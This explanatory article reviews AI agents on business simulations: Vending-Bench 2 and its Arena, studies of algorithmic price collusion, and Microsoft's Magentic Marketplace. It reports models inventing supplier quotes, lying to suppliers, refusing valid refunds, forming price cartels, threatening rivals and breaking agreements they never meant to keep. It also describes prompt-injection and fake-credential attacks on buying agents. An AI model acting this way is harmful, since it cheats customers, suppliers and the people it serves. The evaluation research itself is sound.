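| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | Just under $5,500 |
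| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | $9,235 |

GPT-6 Astra led in late September 2026, with GPT-6 Sol second. The best score had nearly tripled in less than a year, but newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, made only $5,422. xAI's models improved more steadily. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money and finished with an average of $35, but every later version in Andon Labs' comparison did better than the one before.

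Small differences between models mean little. Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives margins of about $2,100 and $1,200 for the two scores. It describes the leaderboard figures as averages of five runs, although its September post gives the same score for Astra as an average of six. Either number is small, perhaps because runs are expensive. A simulated year with Astra costs $810 in model fees, or nearly $4,900 for six.

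Even Astra's balance was only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in the year. Earning that much would take an average profit of over $170 a day, compared with about $41 for Astra. At $1.30 profit per item, as in the first row of the soda example, the machine would have to sell more than 130 items a day. The $63,000 is not the score of someone who played the full year, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the models could improve.

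### Agents that trusted their suppliers

GPT-5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6 mainly because it had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", according to Andon Labs documentation quoted in Futurism. In one case, it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. In another, it bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6.

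GPT-5.1 seems to have paid around twice what it needed to for the drinks. Opus 5.5 paid its own supplier about $2.50 for a Red Bull and a little over $3 for a Monster, though suppliers differ from run to run, so the comparison is rough.

The prices alone don't show whether the suppliers exploited GPT-5.1. The suppliers may have used bait and switch, or they may have named a high price that GPT-5.1 accepted without asking for quotes elsewhere.

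The supplier that closed may not have cheated GPT-5.1 either, because the simulation sometimes puts trusted suppliers out of business. But a competent buyer would have wanted to see the order details before paying, and might have lost less.

The two cases, which Andon Labs presents as examples, show that GPT-5.1 could be careless with money in a simulation where some suppliers were dishonest, but not how often those suppliers cheated it. Later models seem to have been harder to overcharge, since good purchasing was one trait shared by the models at the top of the leaderboard.

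### Invented quotes and false loyalty

In its September 2026 post, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie rather than a slip of memory only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This test is sensible and fairly strict. It would not count an invented price as a lie if the agent didn't have the real price in its context and didn't write down that it was inventing one.

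Recorded cases of models deceiving suppliers in version 2 go back at least to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude World, a website that summarises the findings on this model, describes an email in which Opus 4.6 claimed to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month from only one supplier. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, but the model had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order after sending the email.

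Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that competitors had quoted it 50 to 80 cents a unit for chips, but the simulation's data contained no such quotes. This by itself could be a false memory, and an agent might conceivably forget orders it had placed with other wholesalers, but both errors helped Opus 4.6 bargain. Andon Labs concluded that this model, its successor Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had all been deceptive in pursuit of a higher balance.

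Opus 4.8 behaved much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports no instances of the deception seen in those three models, although Opus 4.8 still took part in some price cartels. It also made less money. Anthropic had reportedly used findings from the Arena to train Opus 4.8, so its clean record with suppliers may partly reflect training against behaviour that this test had revealed, and could be less informative about how it would treat suppliers elsewhere.

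The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a competing distributor with a lower price, which it had made up. Opus 5 then fabricated supplier bids as well, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which cites TechCrunch. (TechRepublic describes Opus 5's $11,182 as the result of a competitive simulation, but Andon Labs lists it as a solo score.)

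Andon Labs quotes Opus 5.5's emails and reasoning at length, which makes the model's lies easier to check. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 had been paying a wholesaler about 1.2 times what it considered a benchmark price for each product. It wanted to pay a new supplier about 0.95 times the benchmark, so it multiplied the old prices by about 0.79 (0.95 / 1.2). This changed the price of a can of Coca-Cola from about $1.20 to $0.95.

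Opus 5.5 sent the new supplier a list of reduced prices and said that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts for months. It had bought from that distributor for only about three weeks. Simply asking for the lower prices would have been ordinary bargaining, but the email made a request for a 21% discount look like a request to continue on the usual terms.

The soda order described earlier also led to a lie. Thirteen steps after paying $1.35 per soda, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched that price, so Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can, or about a quarter. It is unlikely to have forgotten the real price so soon, and $1.00 was the price it had asked its current supplier for and been refused.

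Grok 4.7 told a smaller lie of the same kind. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 for soft drinks to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, before an overnight reply could have arrived, it told another supplier that the first one charged $2.45.

GPT-6 Sol falsely told one supplier that its current supplier had quoted $23.99. Sol was the first OpenAI GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-5.5 had quoted real prices when negotiating, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. Astra also had the highest score, so an agent evidently doesn't need to invent quotes to do well, but this doesn't show whether lying helped the models that did it.

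Some of the deception consisted of saying nothing, as when GPT-6 Sol kept the goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate deliveries sent by mistake. An agent that rereads such a note can repeat the behaviour for the rest of the year. The written policy also makes the behaviour hard to explain as forgetfulness.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of emails, notes and reasoning that Andon Labs selected from long runs. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so six runs produce at least 18,000. A few quotations can prove that a model lied, but not how often it lied or whether it lied more than another model. The claim that "Astra never lied" covers all of Astra's runs, so it depends on how thoroughly Andon Labs searched them. The same is true of the finding that Opus 4.8 did not deceive anyone.

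### Customers who asked for refunds

Reflecting at the end of one year, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. According to Claude World, the model wrote that refusing to pay for alleged product quality problems had saved it hundreds of dollars. This is the model's own estimate, and models in these simulations can be badly wrong about their finances. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrongly thought it had almost no money left.

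The later models were often no more generous with refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs says that Opus 5.5 refused refunds too, and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Andon Labs is less specific about how common the invented quotes were, and it doesn't say how many dollars the customers lost.

An agent can refuse a refund without cheating the customer. Some customers might complain about good products, and an agent that paid every claim without question could easily be cheated. Project Vend's customers would have made false complaints. An honest shopkeeper would look at each complaint, pay the reasonable ones and keep any promise to pay.

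Opus 4.6's strategy is harder to defend because it treated avoiding refunds as a way of saving money. Refusing a refund saves money whether or not the complaint is valid, so the strategy works best when the agent rejects valid claims along with false ones. Ignoring a complaint has the same effect as refusing it, except that the customer gets no answer. Neither necessarily involves a lie, so this is a different kind of misconduct from inventing a competitor's price. GPT-6 Sol was more clearly dishonest when it sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

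In Project Vend in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave discounts to office workers who complained that a colleague had a better deal. Less than a year later, Opus 4.6 praised its own decision to withhold refunds in the simulation. Newer models may be better at protecting a business's money and give less weight to its customers' interests. But the situations also differed. Sonnet was chatting with real people who kept coming back to argue, and it had been told only to make profits and avoid bankruptcy. Opus 4.6 was dealing with simulated customers and had been told that only its final bank balance counted.

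## Cartels and broken agreements between competing agents

Customers in Vending-Bench Arena can switch to a competing agent's machine, unlike those in the single-player version of Vending-Bench 2, who can complain to the agent but can't buy from another machine. The agents running the machines can also email one another, and in most of the rounds that Andon Labs has described since February 2026, some of them used email to fix prices.

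### Machines at one location

The competing machines in the July 2026 round of the Arena stood on a busy tourist street in San Francisco, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The agents still buy from wholesalers, set their own prices and answer customers, but they can also sell stock and send money to each other. Each has a human name, such as Owen, George or Jordan. In the July round, the agents knew that the others were AIs but not which model had which name, so an agent couldn't tell whether it was dealing with a copy of itself or with a model known for breaking agreements.

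Andon Labs lets the agents cooperate but scores each one individually. An agent therefore gains from a price agreement only through its own sales, and it may gain more by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it.

Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, as Andon Labs notes in its post on Opus 4.8. This makes price wars likely. Suppose two machines sell the same soda, which costs them $1.50 a can. At $2.50, customers buy ten cans a day between the two machines, and demand has an elasticity of −1.5, as in the earlier soda example. If both machines charge $2.50, each sells five cans and makes $5.00 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.45, it gets all the customers, sells about 10.3 cans and makes $9.79, while the other makes nothing. The other can then cut its price to $2.40, and so on. By the time both charge $1.60, they sell about 15 cans between them and each makes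 77 cents a day.

Each price cut raises the profit of the agent that makes it, but after the whole series of cuts, both agents have lost most of their profit. Customers get the same soda for 90 cents less. If both agents kept a promise not to sell below $2.50, each machine would again make $5.00 a day, at the customers' expense.

Staying out of the price war didn't help Opus 4.8 either. It priced a Coke well above its competitors and did not lower the price even when sales stopped, describing this in its reasoning as "premium positioning".

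The models also earned less in the Arena than alone. In the table below, the Arena figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are rounded and second-hand, from a RuntimeWire article that the technology site TechFeed summarises in Japanese. The other figures are Andon Labs' own.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | −37% |
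| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Low prices probably explain only part of the difference, since the machines also share one street's customers. But a model that could avoid competing on price would have a lot to gain.

Vending Times wrongly reported that Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest average balance, at $11,182. Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus 5's average over five solo runs. In the Arena, if RuntimeWire's figures are right, Opus 5 came second, about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came a distant third with about $3,200.

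### The first cartel and a rival short of stock

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Every machine at the location was in the cartel, so customers had no cheaper alternative there. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

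This agreement hurt only the customers. Neither account gives the price of water before the agreement, so the size of the overcharge is unclear.

Opus 4.6 treated its rivals worse when it dealt with them one at a time. When GPT-5.2, trading as Owen, ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 noted that it could profit from Owen's urgent need and sold Owen KitKats, Snickers and other goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

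Whether this was exploitation depends on the markup and on Owen's alternatives. Owen would have paid between $1.22 and $1.75 for an item that cost Opus 4.6 $1.00. If Owen could resell it for $2.50, Owen would have made at least 75 cents on something otherwise out of stock. A seller with goods on hand can reasonably charge more than a wholesaler who takes several days to deliver, and 22% doesn't seem like much for that. A 75% markup looks more like taking advantage of Owen's need, though Owen could have refused and waited for a delivery.

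Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret. Giving rivals bad advice was deceit, though keeping a good supplier secret is ordinary competition. The rivals paid too much for their stock and may have passed some of the extra cost on to their customers. Several simulated months later, Opus 4.6 denied having misdirected them, but this is weaker evidence of deceit because the model may have forgotten the original emails.

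In another Arena case, GLM-5, a Chinese model, posed as Claude's teammate and got it to reveal its strategy. This harmed Claude rather than customers, who lose nothing when one seller learns another's plans and might even gain if the first then competes harder. Because the Arena scores agents individually, a seller should be suspicious of anyone who claims to be a teammate.

### Agents that joined and agents that proposed

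Models are hard to sort into those that collude and those that don't, as GPT-5.5's behavior shows. In a round against Opus 4.7, it made more money and behaved well in most respects, but it took part in price cartels. In a later round against Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it never accepted an invitation to collude. The invitations may have been less attractive, or the model's behavior may vary from game to game, and Andon Labs ran the later round only five times.

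Opus 4.8 colluded with its rivals, although Andon Labs found no deception in its emails to suppliers. Andon Labs says the model fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models but also agreed to allocate markets, which means dividing up products or customers with other sellers to avoid competing for them. If only one machine sells water and only another sells soda, each can charge a monopoly price even if the sellers never discuss prices.

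In one case Opus 4.8 considered whether a proposed agreement was the kind of collusion that could get it reported, then accepted the offer and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. A few steps later it noted that "the collusion held perfectly". All the sellers had kept to the agreement, and customers paid more as a result.

Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened rivals with price wars to make them keep to agreed prices. When an agent called Eastport charged less than the agreed price, Opus 4.8 told it that Opus 4.8 and Jordan had much deeper reserves and that Eastport would run out of money first. The threat was meant to prevent a price war, which usually benefits customers, at least while it lasts. If Eastport had given in, its customers would have lost a discount.

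Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude too. It turned down a plan to raise prices with George because it was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks such refusals came more from fear of the consequences than from ethics, and contrasts them with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Both kinds of refusal have the same result for customers, but one based on fear may not hold if the agent becomes confident that nobody would catch it.

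In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel in its five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs describes it considering a price agreement with its competitor Owen because "penny wars" were hurting them both. Fable 5 reasoned that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and that, at worst, Owen would ignore the proposal. Earlier in the same run, it had ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal.

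Five games are too few to show how often a model starts cartels, so Andon Labs did another 24 runs in a separate business simulation of its own. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If both models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in ten (Fisher's exact test), so the runs make it more likely that Fable 5 colludes more but don't settle the question.

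Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to rival agents as Opus 4.8, and more than twice the proportion of them were about coordination, which implies roughly twelve times as many coordination emails or more. An agent that sends more emails has more chances to form a cartel, but the higher proportion means that volume alone doesn't explain the difference in coordination emails.

A count of cartels would leave out some of Fable 5's behaviour. According to the news site NeuronFeed, it once refused an invitation in writing, saying it could not and would not enter any agreement to fix prices, but privately reasoned that matching its competitors' higher prices instead of undercutting them "would likely maximize profit for everyone". Economists call this tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high by watching each other without making a deal. The written refusal wasn't a lie, since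 Fable 5 made no agreement, but customers would pay the same price as under a cartel.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. This would harm the competitor first, and then the competitor's customers. Fable 5 still finished the round behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 was willing to lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model may have avoided misconduct that was easy to detect rather than misconduct that did the most harm. One refusal is weak evidence for this. Another possible explanation is that models' training data contains far more material condemning insurance fraud than material condemning keeping vending prices up.

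### Fourteen broken agreements

In the July 2026 round, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed. Sol proposed an agreement to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then broke it by charging $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Inc. Russia. Opus 5 matched Sol's price the next day, and Sol then asked the experiment's nominal management to fine or disqualify it.

Opus 5 lost a night's water sales, but customers gained very little. After Opus 5 matched Sol's price, both machines charged $2.14 for a bottle that had cost them $1.50. The minimum had effectively dropped by one cent, and the two sellers still earned 64 cents a bottle.

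Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games of the round. In total, it broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

These counts don't show which model was the least trustworthy partner, because they don't account for how many agreements each one made. A model that breaks eleven of its twenty agreements has still kept more than a model that breaks its only one. Opus 5 colluded in every game and may have had many more agreements to break. The three models also played in the same games, so one quarrel could lead to several breaches by the same agent. The researchers acknowledge that Vending-Bench is more useful for individual observations than for confident comparisons of how reliable different models are.

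The accounts of Opus 5's planning are more damaging than its total, because they describe it agreeing to minimum prices while already planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. Its promise was therefore false from the start, unlike one broken only after a rival cheats. This harmed the other sellers, who kept their prices up because they relied on the promise, though buyers of the undercut items may have benefited.

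Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by product category. It became a wholesaler to its rivals, offered them discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. A competitor that accepted got cheaper stock but gave up control of its prices, so the savings might never have reached its customers.

Earlier Claude models had done this too. Andon Labs had already reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, as a group, used supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, and Fable 5 had made a similar plan. A pattern that recurs across several releases is better evidence of a tendency than any single email, although all these models come from one developer and were tested in the same kind of simulation.

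### A round without a cartel

In September 2026, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Two months earlier, Opus 5 had colluded in every game.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished within $200 of each other at around $8,000. The three agents formed no cartels and did not coordinate their prices, but Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers.

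Opus 5.5 had many opportunities to collude in the Arena and took none of them, which is fairly strong evidence that it avoids collusion there. The reason is less clear. If Anthropic used findings from the Arena in training it, as it reportedly did with Opus 4.8, the model may have learned to refuse cartels in this kind of game but would not necessarily refuse them elsewhere. Another possible reason GPT-6 Sol did not collude is that it met only rivals who were unwilling to form a cartel.

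### Controlled studies of pricing

The Arena can't measure exactly how much a cartel costs customers, because nobody knows what the same machines would have charged without one. Economists avoid this problem by using markets simple enough that they can calculate both the competitive price and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used such a market to test simple learning algorithms, years before anyone put language models in charge of shops. In their basic version, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first is

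share₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents people who buy nothing. The 0.25 determines how readily customers switch. If it were smaller, nearly everyone would buy from the cheaper seller, as in the Arena.

The competitive price is about 1.47, where neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. At that price, about 94 of 100 potential customers buy, and each seller makes a profit of about 22. If the sellers acted as one company, they would both charge about 1.92. Only about 73 people would buy, but each seller would make about 34. Full collusion raises the price by 31% and each seller's profit by about half. About 73 customers pay more, and another 21 no longer buy.

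The algorithms in that study learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without exchanging any messages. When one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while before both gradually raised their prices again. But they needed a very large number of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that companies would see the same thing in a real market.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) removed much of that doubt in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw recent prices and profits, read notes it had left for itself, and chose a new price. The agents could not write to each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion, but they still quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

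The wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. One version told the agents to maximise profit in the long run, and another also reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but higher with the first. The agents' concern about starting a price war also helped to keep prices up. Fable 5 wrote something similar about penny wars two years later.

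If one sentence about a competitor's prices can change how much GPT-4 raises its own, a model's record in the Arena partly depends on the Arena's instructions. Those instructions tell an agent to maximise its bank balance, and the same model might form fewer cartels if given a different goal. This is another reason to be careful about treating a count such as 9 of 12 as a fixed property of Fable 5.

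*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that sold more than one product and decided how much of each to supply. Without any instruction to collude, the agents divided the market by specialising in different products, and each could dominate its own. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 tried to reach a similar result by email. The controlled study suggests that agents may not need emails to divide a market, although specialising can also be a normal response to competition when one seller is better at making something.

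In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested how messages between language-model sellers affect collusion. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid meets a seller's offer. Sellers colluded more when they could communicate, and some models colluded more than others. Oversight and urgent messages from an authority also affected the sellers' behaviour.

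These studies support part of what the Arena seems to show. Language models can keep prices high without a human telling them to, and messages between sellers make this easier. The studies provide little evidence about false promises, threats or charging high prices to a rival that has run out of stock, because the simplest markets don't allow these behaviours. Nearly all the evidence on them comes from the Arena, where a round consists of a handful of games and each agent's behaviour depends on which other agents it meets.

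## Buying agents among many sellers in Magentic Marketplace

Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest item, so a seller there gains little from an attractive description. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's October 2025 simulation, the customers are language-model agents too. They read sellers' descriptions, ask questions and decide whom to pay, so a seller can win a sale in several ways other than charging less.

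### From search to payment

Bansal and colleagues call the buyers "assistant agents" and the sellers "service agents". An assistant might start with a customer's request for a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It doesn't know which restaurants offer all of this or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget.

The assistant sends a search query to the marketplace, which returns the names and descriptions of some businesses. It then messages the ones that look promising to ask about dishes, prices and amenities. A service agent can reply in ordinary text or send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. To buy, the assistant sends a payment that identifies the proposal it is accepting. Service agents cannot search for customers, so they compete only through their descriptions and replies.

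Besides the market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, the researchers built a smaller one with 33 customers and 99 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of markets and contractors in the other. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities. The researchers ran each experiment five times. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They also tested three smaller models that anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B.

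Each purchase adds V × F − P to consumer welfare, where V is the order's value, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement, and P is its price. Suppose the flautas and a drink cost $15 on average. V is twice the average price, or $30. Restaurants A and B both have the right amenities, but A charges $17 and B charges $12.

utility from A = $30 × 1 − $17 = $13

utility from B = $30 × 1 − $12 = $18

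An assistant that picks A therefore reduces consumer welfare by $5, even though the customer gets everything on the list.

### Longer lists led to worse choices

The researchers compared two kinds of search. In the realistic version, the assistant wrote its own query and got results in pages of ten businesses, matched on menu items. In the ideal version, it received the three best matches and only had to talk to those businesses and choose among them.

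With ideal search, GPT-4.1 came very close to the highest possible welfare. The paper reports the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a blog post by Bansal and colleagues reports it for GPT-5 and the two Claude models instead.

With realistic search, the proprietary models did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of amenities. But they did not beat a random choice among restaurants that had both the dishes and the amenities. That random choice ignores price, so the models' main difficulty was probably finding a suitable restaurant.

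Welfare fell for every model when the number of search results increased from 3 to 100, even though an agent can contact a hundred restaurants more easily than a person can. The table shows approximate total welfare for the restaurant market with 100 customers, where the best possible total was about $2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
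| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | −65% |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 | −44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | −21% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | −8% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | −4% |

The changes for Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the rounded totals. The blog post's text gives GPT-5's final total as $1,400, but the post's chart and the paper's percentage both indicate about $1,100. With Sonnet 4, the average customer's gain fell from $18 to $6. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have declined less with more reasoning.

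Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. It sent more than 110 messages per customer when it had 100 search results, but customer welfare still fell by a fifth. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists do harm partly because agents tend to accept early offers. An agent that contacts three restaurants, all suitable, can safely take the first offer it gets. If it contacts 30 and only three are suitable, the first offer will come from a suitable one only a tenth of the time, assuming they all reply equally fast. The extra conversations also take up space in the context window.

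### Taking the first offer

Agents accepted the first proposal they received far more often than later ones. The researchers call this first-proposal bias. The blog post gives these acceptance rates:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
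| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in the contractor market it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases to show any preference.

The paper reports that a fast reply gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But GPT-4.1 accepted first proposals only 4.5 times as often as third proposals, and the ratio is undefined for a model that never accepts a third. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each row may describe as few as 15 purchases. In that case, if Sonnet 4.5 had accepted one more third proposal instead of a first, its ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. The preference for the first proposal is much too strong to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

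The bias also harms the customer only if a better offer would have come later. The researchers used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered. If the businesses in the proposal test were identical too, the agents lost nothing by taking the first offer. In the larger markets, prices and amenities differed, so taking the first offer could leave the customer with a worse deal.

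A seller can profit from this habit without lying. Suppose restaurant A in the earlier example spends $8 on the meal and replies before restaurant B. The assistant accepts A's price of $17, and A makes $9. If the assistant had waited for B's offer of $12, A would have had to charge less than $12 to win the order and would have made less than $4. A can therefore spend up to about $5 an order on replying faster and still earn more than it would by cutting its price. The customer pays $5 more than a careful shopper would, but this isn't exploitation, because nobody has pressed, flattered or deceived the assistant.

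If many sellers noticed this, they would invest in speed instead of better food or lower prices. The simulation didn't test whether they would notice, because its agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next.

The order of search results mattered less to most models. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, but Qwen3-4B picked the last one on the list 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

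### False credentials and planted instructions

To see how far a dishonest seller could mislead the assistants, Bansal and colleagues rewrote some of the businesses' descriptions. They compared an honest description with five kinds of manipulation:

- False credentials, such as invented restaurant awards and certifications.
- Social proof, meaning made-up reviews and claims of huge popularity.
- Fear of loss, in the form of invented health warnings about competing restaurants.
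- A basic prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it.
- A stronger prompt injection that claimed there was an emergency and accused competitors of wrongdoing.

They then measured how many payments, out of a possible three, went to the manipulative business and to the honest ones.

| Buying model | Credentials, social proof and fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
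| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version reduced payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of 3 |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
| gpt-oss-20b | False credentials and social proof increased payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
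| Qwen3-4B | False credentials and social proof increased payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to tell | Too few payments to tell |

The paper and the blog post don't fully agree on these results. The post's text says Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.5. A caption in the post also describes GPT-4.1 as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the paper describes both as fairly resistant. Both sources report that GPT-4o and the two smaller models could not resist prompt injection.

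A model can resist false credentials by recognising that they are false or by ignoring credentials altogether. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because it had no restaurant with a real award. An assistant that ignores everything a restaurant claims about itself is hard to deceive, but it also misses honest information that its customer would want.

### How much a claim or a rating is worth

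The same models that resisted manipulation in Magentic Marketplace reacted strongly to much milder claims in another experiment. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two product pages in a realistic web shop and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or that Wirecutter, a product-review site, recommended it. When the two products had the same price and rating, a favourable sentence raised the chance that an agent would choose the product by an average of 57 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 56 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5.

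One likely reason for the difference is that the added sentence was often the only difference between the products, whereas Magentic's assistants also had to consider price and amenities. When products differed in price and rating, the effect of the added sentences fell to 13 points for GPT-5 but was still 30 for GPT-4.1. The fake awards in Magentic Marketplace were also much less subtle, which may have made them easier to dismiss. Some of the added sentences offered a real benefit, such as free shipping or a free second item, so choosing that product was sensible.

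Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people. Their figures support this less clearly for the added sentences. Thirty human participants who saw the unmatched products shifted by 9.9 points, and nine of the 17 models shifted by less. Agents were much more sensitive than people to ratings. A higher rating made GPT-5 about 62 points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for the human participants.

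Preferring a higher-rated product is reasonable if the ratings are genuine. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) show how much a seller could gain from slightly inflated ones. Their agents chose one of eight products on a simulated shopping page, where the researchers had randomly changed the ratings, prices and positions. Adding 0.1 to the rating of a product that an agent chose 10% of the time raised its share to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. The agents could not tell that the researchers had altered a rating, and they would not be able to tell if a seller had paid for reviews.

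An "Overall Pick" badge from the platform had a larger effect on two of the models, raising the same 10% share to 24.3% with Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-4.1 the badge raised it to 19.9%, about as much as the higher rating did. A "Sponsored" label lowered the share slightly with all three. The statistical model behind these figures also gives the price increase that a badge can offset. For Sonnet 4, the badge adds 1.060 to a product's score, while price enters the score as −1.623 × ln(price). The seller can therefore raise its price until

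1.623 × ln(new price / old price) = 1.060

which makes the new price e^0.653, or about 1.92 times the old one. A seller that could obtain the badge dishonestly could charge 92% more for the same product without losing sales to this agent.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this kind of premium directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They added a claim to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The table shows the resulting premiums for headphones.

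| Claim added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
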